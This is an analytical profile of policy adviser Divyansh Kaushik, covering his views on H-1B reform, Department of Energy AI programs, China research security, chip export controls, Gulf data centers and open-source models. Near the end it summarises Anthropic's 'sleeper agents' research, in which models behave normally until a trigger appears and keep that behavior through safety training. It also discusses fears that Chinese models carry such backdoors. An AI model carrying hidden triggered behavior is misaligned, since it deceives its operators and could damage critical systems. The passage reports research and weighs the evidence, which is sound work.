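Many critics of the H-1B believe that it lets employers replace Americans with cheaper workers who can't easily quit. The essay accepts much of this criticism, including that staffing firms push wages down and that limits on changing jobs make competition unfair, but recommends choosing better-paid workers and giving them more freedom. It adds that the median foreign-born worker in science and technology earns $17,000 more than the median native-born one.

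The $17,000 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers all foreign-born workers in these fields, including people who have been in the country for decades, so it shows little about recent H-1B workers. A high average salary for immigrants also can't show what other people's wages would have been without them. Ranking by salary is a better answer to the complaint about cheap labor, since an employer can hardly undercut American wages by offering more than its competitors.

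The Trump administration has since moved in a similar direction. It has been replacing the simple H-1B lottery with one that gives higher-paid applicants better odds, and in September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicted that the two changes together would reduce innovation and push work abroad without protecting American workers. Much of its objection seems to concern the fee, so it doesn't settle whether choosing by salary would work on its own.

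Congress has been slower to act. In April 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill to exempt people with advanced American degrees in science and technology from the green-card limits, according to NAFSA's *Keep STEM Talent Act*. Similar proposals had failed before.

### The Department of Energy

In September 2023, Kaushik submitted a written statement, *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (Kaushik, 2023), to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The Department of Energy runs the 17 national laboratories, which have some of the world's fastest supercomputers and large collections of scientific data. In the statement, Kaushik supported two proposals already before the committee.

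One was an office for critical and emerging technologies, which would draw on all the laboratories to assess how the United States compared with its rivals and warn of surprises. The other was Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a program that would cost several billion dollars a year. Under FASST, the department would train models on scientific data, for example to predict how power grids behave, and build tools for testing other developers' models, including foreign ones.

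Most of the statement is general praise for these plans, but he was more cautious about training models on classified information. He thought the department needed such models for work such as nuclear deterrence and defense against biological attack, but warned that such a model would also give an adversary "a single point of attack". One system would hold secrets that had been kept in many separate places, and someone who gained access to it might extract them by asking questions. He raised the danger twice and asked for secure systems, but did not explain how to make them secure.

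The department announced an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December. In July 2024 senators introduced a bill to authorize FASST, but Congress didn't pass it before its term ended. In November 2025 Trump ordered the department to begin the Genesis Mission, which uses the laboratories' computers and data to build AI models for science, as FASST would have. Much of the idea has survived under this other name. Kaushik was one of its supporters but doesn't seem to have originated it.

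### His influence on Congress

Kaushik's biographies say he played "a key role" in founding the GRAD Caucus, which began in July 2022, and some independent evidence supports this. In *JSPG celebrates the newly established graduate student caucus*, Bankston, who ran a science-policy journal, credited graduate student leaders at Carnegie Mellon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had started work on the caucus in 2019. Kaushik was in charge of external affairs for Carnegie Mellon's graduate assembly that year, so he was very probably one of them.

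Bankston didn't name Kaushik or any of the other students, and press and congressional accounts don't seem to either. The GRAD Caucus gave an MIT address for inquiries, which suggests that students there did much of the work. The caucus was still on the Committee on House Administration's register in May 2024, with two of its four original leaders. A caucus can hold briefings and bring members together, but it cannot pass laws.

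There is less evidence that he influenced the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that provided $52 billion in incentives for making semiconductors in the United States. Carnegie Mellon University credits Kaushik with studying the security of foreign-made computer components and helping politicians understand the risks to Americans' data and the supply of parts. The university doesn't name a politician he advised or a provision he affected, and no press or congressional source seems to connect him with the law.

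Congress approved the act in late July 2022, and his first publication about it on the FAS site appeared on August 11, so his published work for FAS can't have shaped the text. He had been lobbying since 2018, however, and could have advised congressional offices before the act passed, or he could have worked on how agencies carried out the law.

Congress also rejected the part of the package closest to his later immigration proposals, an exemption from green-card limits for immigrants with advanced science and technology degrees. The House had voted for the exemption. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, objected to putting immigration measures in other bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Science, Technology Immigration Measure Gets Eleventh-Hour Plea*. Negotiators left the exemption out of the final law, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

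## Beacon Global Strategies, the Senate testimony and his views on China and chips

At the Federation of American Scientists, Kaushik tried to persuade officials to adopt particular policies. He now advises companies affected by such policies at Beacon, and still comments publicly on some of the same subjects.

### What Beacon sells

The Intercept (2015) reported that former senior officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the CIA founded Beacon Global Strategies in 2013, and that its early clients were mainly defense contractors. It now works for a wider range of businesses. According to the firm's *Practice Areas*, it helps defense and aerospace companies win orders, helps other firms sell to the intelligence agencies, and advises multinationals on how political crises could affect them. It also offers strategic communications and support with business deals.

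Kaushik works in Beacon's technology policy practice, whose clients are technology companies. A company planning a data center abroad, for example, might want to know whether the U.S. government will probably let it ship the chips there. Beacon Global Strategies (2024) praised his knowledge of AI and his work on technology policy when it announced his appointment, but did not describe his day-to-day duties.

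In January 2026 Beacon opened a separate practice for export controls, the government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell to which countries. Meghan Harris, who leads it, had worked on these rules at the White House and in the semiconductor industry. Her senior adviser, Kevin Kurland, had spent almost three decades at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls. Beacon's announcement doesn't mention Kaushik, though the practice's subject overlaps with his.

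Kurland said that companies need advisers who can help them anticipate new rules and "inform policy decisions before they happen". So clients are paying for help with both predicting the rules and influencing them. One such rule change came on the day of Beacon's announcement, presumably by coincidence, when BIS relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China.

### Clients and disclosure

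Kaushik advises companies at Beacon and also comments on policy, so his clients may gain or lose from the rules he discusses. A chip designer could profit from permission to sell in China, while an American company that competes with Chinese AI developers might prefer a ban. Readers therefore can't tell from his job alone which rules his clients would prefer, or whether they have a stake in a particular rule.

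Beacon's website describes its clients by industry but doesn't name them. In 2015 the firm did not answer The Intercept's questions about its clients and its work for them. It said that it did not lobby, and it had not registered as a lobbying firm. Federal law requires registration only in narrow circumstances.

Siviq's page *Beacon Global Strategies LLC*, which compiles tax filings, lists two past clients of the firm. The more recent was American Edge, a technology-industry advocacy group, which paid Beacon $640,000 in 2022. Kaushik joined Beacon two years later, and nothing connects him with that work.

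Neither Kaushik nor Beacon appears to have said publicly which companies he advises. Consultants usually keep this confidential, and their silence isn't evidence that a client shaped what they say. Many large companies would dislike at least one of his public positions. In 2024 he told Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that a company investing in China was "inherently supporting an authoritarian regime" and couldn't know whether its money was also paying for forced labor.

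He said this on September 12, 2024, at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, where he also submitted written testimony. Beacon had announced his appointment three months earlier. The official record, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), lists him only as a senior fellow of American Policy Ventures. His written testimony gives him the same title and includes a short biography that mentions his former post at FAS but not his current one at Beacon.

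Most readers would assume the fellowship was his main job, although Beacon calls it non-resident. No senator asked about his employer, and nothing in the transcript suggests he was speaking for a client. Still, naming Beacon would have given the committee a fuller picture. In an interview about chips the following year, he appeared as a Beacon adviser.

### The argument for narrow security measures

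The hearing was about advanced computing at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Kaushik appeared with Helena Fu, who ran the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, and Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He argued that China was a serious threat to American research but that the United States should keep recruiting scientists from abroad, including from China.

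Kaushik began *Written Testimony of Dr. Divyansh Kaushik* by saying that China wanted to dominate advanced computing and AI by 2030 and had raised its research budget by 10% a year for seven years. He said it was also copying American laboratories, and quoted a Chinese planning text that named Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as models for new Chinese laboratories. The full passage also names Germany's Helmholtz centers, which he left out when he spoke, so China was studying successful laboratories in general, not only American ones.

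Kaushik next argued that Chinese civilian research serves the military. He quoted a 2018 article by You Zheng, a vice president of Tsinghua University, who wrote that the university was building a laboratory for military AI and pursuing basic AI research "with military requirements as a guide". The article is good evidence about AI at Tsinghua, but Kaushik went well beyond it at the hearing when he said that Chinese universities had declared all their basic research to be for military gain.

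He also described Chinese law more carefully in writing than in person. A 2017 law requires Chinese citizens and organizations to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". In writing, he concluded that even well-meaning researchers "may be legally obligated" to pass on information, but he told the senators that the law required them to share all of it. The words he quoted support the written version, because they would let the state demand help but don't order every scientist to report everything.

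He weighed these dangers against America's dependence on foreign talent. Of the world's top AI researchers, 59% worked in the United States, but only 20% had taken their first degree there. Among the top 0.5%, the figures were 65% and 35%. China produced twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, which could keep up only by recruiting from the rest of the world. These percentages don't show how many of the foreign-educated researchers came from China, which matters for judging how much the United States would lose by restricting Chinese researchers.

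Kaushik concluded that security measures should be "a scalpel", not "a sledgehammer". He opposed a blanket ban on employing people from particular countries at the laboratories, and most of his suggestions concerned the research itself. He wanted laboratories to separate open work from secure work. An Air Force laboratory in Rome, New York, does this by meeting university researchers in a building outside its gate. He questioned why the National Science Foundation had funded work on hypersonics, which has obvious military uses, as basic research. He also said existing rules did too little to protect projects that laboratories and universities carry out with companies.

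Kaushik also suggested giving scientists real cases instead of general warnings. He cited an email, published after an investigation at the MD Anderson cancer center, that explicitly directed someone to transfer privileged information. Researchers want evidence, he said, and would take the risk more seriously if they saw it.

### One in a thousand

Kaushik wrote that the measures should target only "those 1 in 1000 individuals" who were acting in bad faith. The figure comes from Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, who said in 2019 that 99.9% of the roughly 350,000 Chinese students in the country were there legitimately.

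Evanina seems to have meant that nearly all of them were honest. Taken literally, 0.1% of 350,000 is 350 people, but he didn't describe a count, and investigators could hardly have made one, since successful spies are hard to find. His remark also covered students of every subject and level, so it can't show whether bad faith is more or less common among researchers working on advanced chips or at a national laboratory.

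Even if the figure were right, finding those people would be difficult. Suppose a screening system caught 90% of the 350 and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. It would catch 315 people acting in bad faith and flag about 3,500 innocent students, or 11 for each person correctly caught. Targeted screening would need much better information than governments usually have about a visa applicant.

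More importantly, the figure doesn't fit his point about Chinese law. If the state can compel honest researchers to help, the danger isn't limited to those who arrive intending to steal. Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, made a similar point, citing a report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies on China's recruitment of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Barrasso said those scientists then helped China develop military technology. Screening researchers for bad intentions when they arrive would miss someone who decides to leave ten years later.

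Separating open from secure research deals with this problem better, because it limits what people can learn, whatever their intentions. It is also the part of Kaushik's plan that depends least on the one-in-a-thousand figure.

He gave Presidential Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in 2020, as an example of the scalpel. He told the senators that it bars certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian research for military purposes. That is much narrower than a ban on all Chinese students, but it depends on where people have studied or worked rather than on what they have done. It can therefore exclude an honest graduate of a listed university or admit a dishonest one from elsewhere.

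The proclamation's breadth also depends on which institutions count. The strongest candidates are the "Seven Sons of National Defense", universities that, according to Kaushik, spend at least half their research budgets on military products. If Tsinghua also counted because of You's article, the measure would exclude graduates of what Kaushik called China's equivalent of MIT. The proclamation isn't narrow enough to single out one person in a thousand, though Kaushik may be right that its benefits outweigh its harms.

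The sharpest disagreement of the hearing was also about the Seven Sons. In his written testimony, Kaushik counted at least 60 papers in 2024 that researchers affiliated with the national laboratories had written with scientists at these universities. Fu told Barrasso that the department had no ongoing bilateral cooperation with them. Both statements can be true, since individual scientists can write papers together without an agreement between their institutions. Kaushik said that nobody with federal research money should work with researchers at the seven universities.

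He was much more welcoming on immigration. When Senator Angus King of Maine asked whether the government should "staple a green card to diplomas", subject to security checks, Kaushik called the idea worth considering and suggested adding sanctions for people found guilty of espionage. He cited research finding that more than half of the AI PhD graduates who left the United States gave the immigration system as a reason.

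### Selling chips to China

The fullest public account of his later views on chips comes from a June 2025 interview on TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN Digest's *National security advisor Divyansh Kaushik on AI diffusion to the Gulf* (2025) is an automated summary of the interview, so the wording may not be his and some details may be wrong.

Kaushik supports export controls but doesn't expect them to stop China from developing AI. He said nobody had ever frozen a rival's progress in a technology race. He wants the United States to develop AI first and keep extending its lead, with controls as one part of the effort.

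He thought the controls had worked best on the machines that make chips. China can't buy the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits with short-wavelength light. Its manufacturers have to print a single layer in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and allows more errors. Kaushik estimated this had set the Chinese chip industry back seven to ten years. He said only about 20% of the dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei's Ascend AI chips were usable, so Huawei needed heavy state support to make them.

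The controls had also failed to stop Huawei from obtaining about 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Kaushik estimated was enough for 900,000 to 1 million chips. He expected Chinese demand to use up most of them, leaving few for export. A Malaysian minister announced a data center with 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, then backtracked. Kaushik considered the number too small to matter.

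He also said that Huawei's latest server used technology that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had introduced seven years earlier, and made up for this by linking more chips together. Chinese AI models evidently don't lag American ones by as much as the chips do. At the Senate hearing, he had described the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as "very competitive" with American ones, four months before they alarmed investors worldwide.

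Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) warned that export controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. But those engineers could do even more with a larger supply of chips, so DeepSeek's success doesn't show that selling to China would have slowed Chinese progress. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objected more modestly that controls on chips and hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI, a point Kaushik had already accepted.

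Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) explained that the Trump administration had a different reason for selling: it wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip somewhat below the company's best. Within days his AI adviser, David Sacks, doubted that the plan would work, because China appeared to be rejecting the chips.

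BIS put the decision into effect on January 13, 2026. It used to refuse such sales by default, and now considers each application separately. Sellers must certify, among other things, that an export won't significantly delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity from American customers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

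China then let a few important AI companies buy the H200 while steering others toward Huawei and its competitor Cambricon. MERICS, a German research institute on China, saw signs that these suppliers couldn't meet the country's needs, which supports Kaushik's low opinion of Huawei's production. The former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* also supports that opinion, rejecting Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind".

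If Chinese companies are short of chips, though, selling them the H200 relieves the shortage. The chip is about six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best Nvidia could sell there, and by August 2026 Beijing was loosening its own restrictions on American chips, Business Standard (2026) reported. Kaushik gave his interview before the decision to allow H200 sales. His reasoning seems to count against that decision, but he might defend sales that keep China a generation behind, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

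### Data centers in the Gulf

In May 2025 Trump announced that American companies would take part in large AI projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He offered chips in return for investment in the United States and security promises. Biden's rules had focused more on preventing chip smuggling, keeping AI development from moving to the Gulf and stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power remotely.

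Kaushik asked whether those promises would bind the Gulf governments or only particular companies. A promise by one company would be of little use if the government could move the chips to another company. He also asked whether a data center could hold Huawei equipment alongside American chips.

He used Microsoft's April 2024 investment of $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, as his model. The US and Emirati governments supported it with an agreement that required G42 to phase out Chinese hardware and restrict access by military and intelligence services. In June 2025, he thought the newer deals were not yet that specific.

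The administration was divided. Supporters wanted to establish American technology in the region before China did, while opponents worried about the risks of sending the chips abroad, according to Metacast's *The Big Gulf AI Deal That's Divided the White House* (2025). Kaushik's conditions would reduce those risks only if someone enforced them. The United States can refuse to send more chips, but it can't easily take back the ones already in the Gulf. Very strict conditions could also push a Gulf government toward Huawei, though that threat is weaker if Huawei has few chips to spare, as Kaushik believed.

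### Open-source models

Kaushik was more enthusiastic about exporting software. Some countries, which he called geopolitical swing states, were using Chinese technology but might be persuaded to change. He wanted the United States to flood them with American open-source models, which anyone can download and run. He said few people in Kenya would pay $200 a month for a leading American model, so they would default to a free Chinese one. He proposed that two federal lenders, the Development Finance Corporation and the Export-Import Bank, pay for the American alternative.

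He soon had reason to worry. A study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, found that Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, however, so its traffic is a poor guide to what people in Kenya use. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), which reported the OpenRouter figures, also found that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lagged behind Chinese ones at coding and other tasks. Cheap loans would help less if the American models were worse.

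He also considered Chinese models a security risk. He said that DeepSeek had documented ties to the Chinese military and that someone had since removed the evidence from the internet, which makes the claim hard to check. He feared that a Chinese model could contain hidden behavior that did damage months or years after a power company or phone maker had installed it. He cited a paper on "sleeper agents" from the American AI company Anthropic, whose researchers had trained models to behave normally until a particular signal appeared in their input. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behavior.

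The experiment shows that a developer could build such a model and that ordinary testing might miss it, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek built one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* objected that people who want to restrict Chinese open models usually cite security threats with little or no evidence. It argued that bans would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, as it said tariffs on Chinese electric cars had done.

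Kaushik complained that the United States controlled its technology exports but had no comparable restrictions on imports of Chinese AI software. The case for such restrictions is strongest for power grids and other critical systems, where one hidden trigger could do great harm and the operator can afford an alternative. It is much weaker for a student or a small business using a free model. His critics at Brookings largely agree with his plan to offer better American models, which doesn't depend on the sleeper-agent threat.
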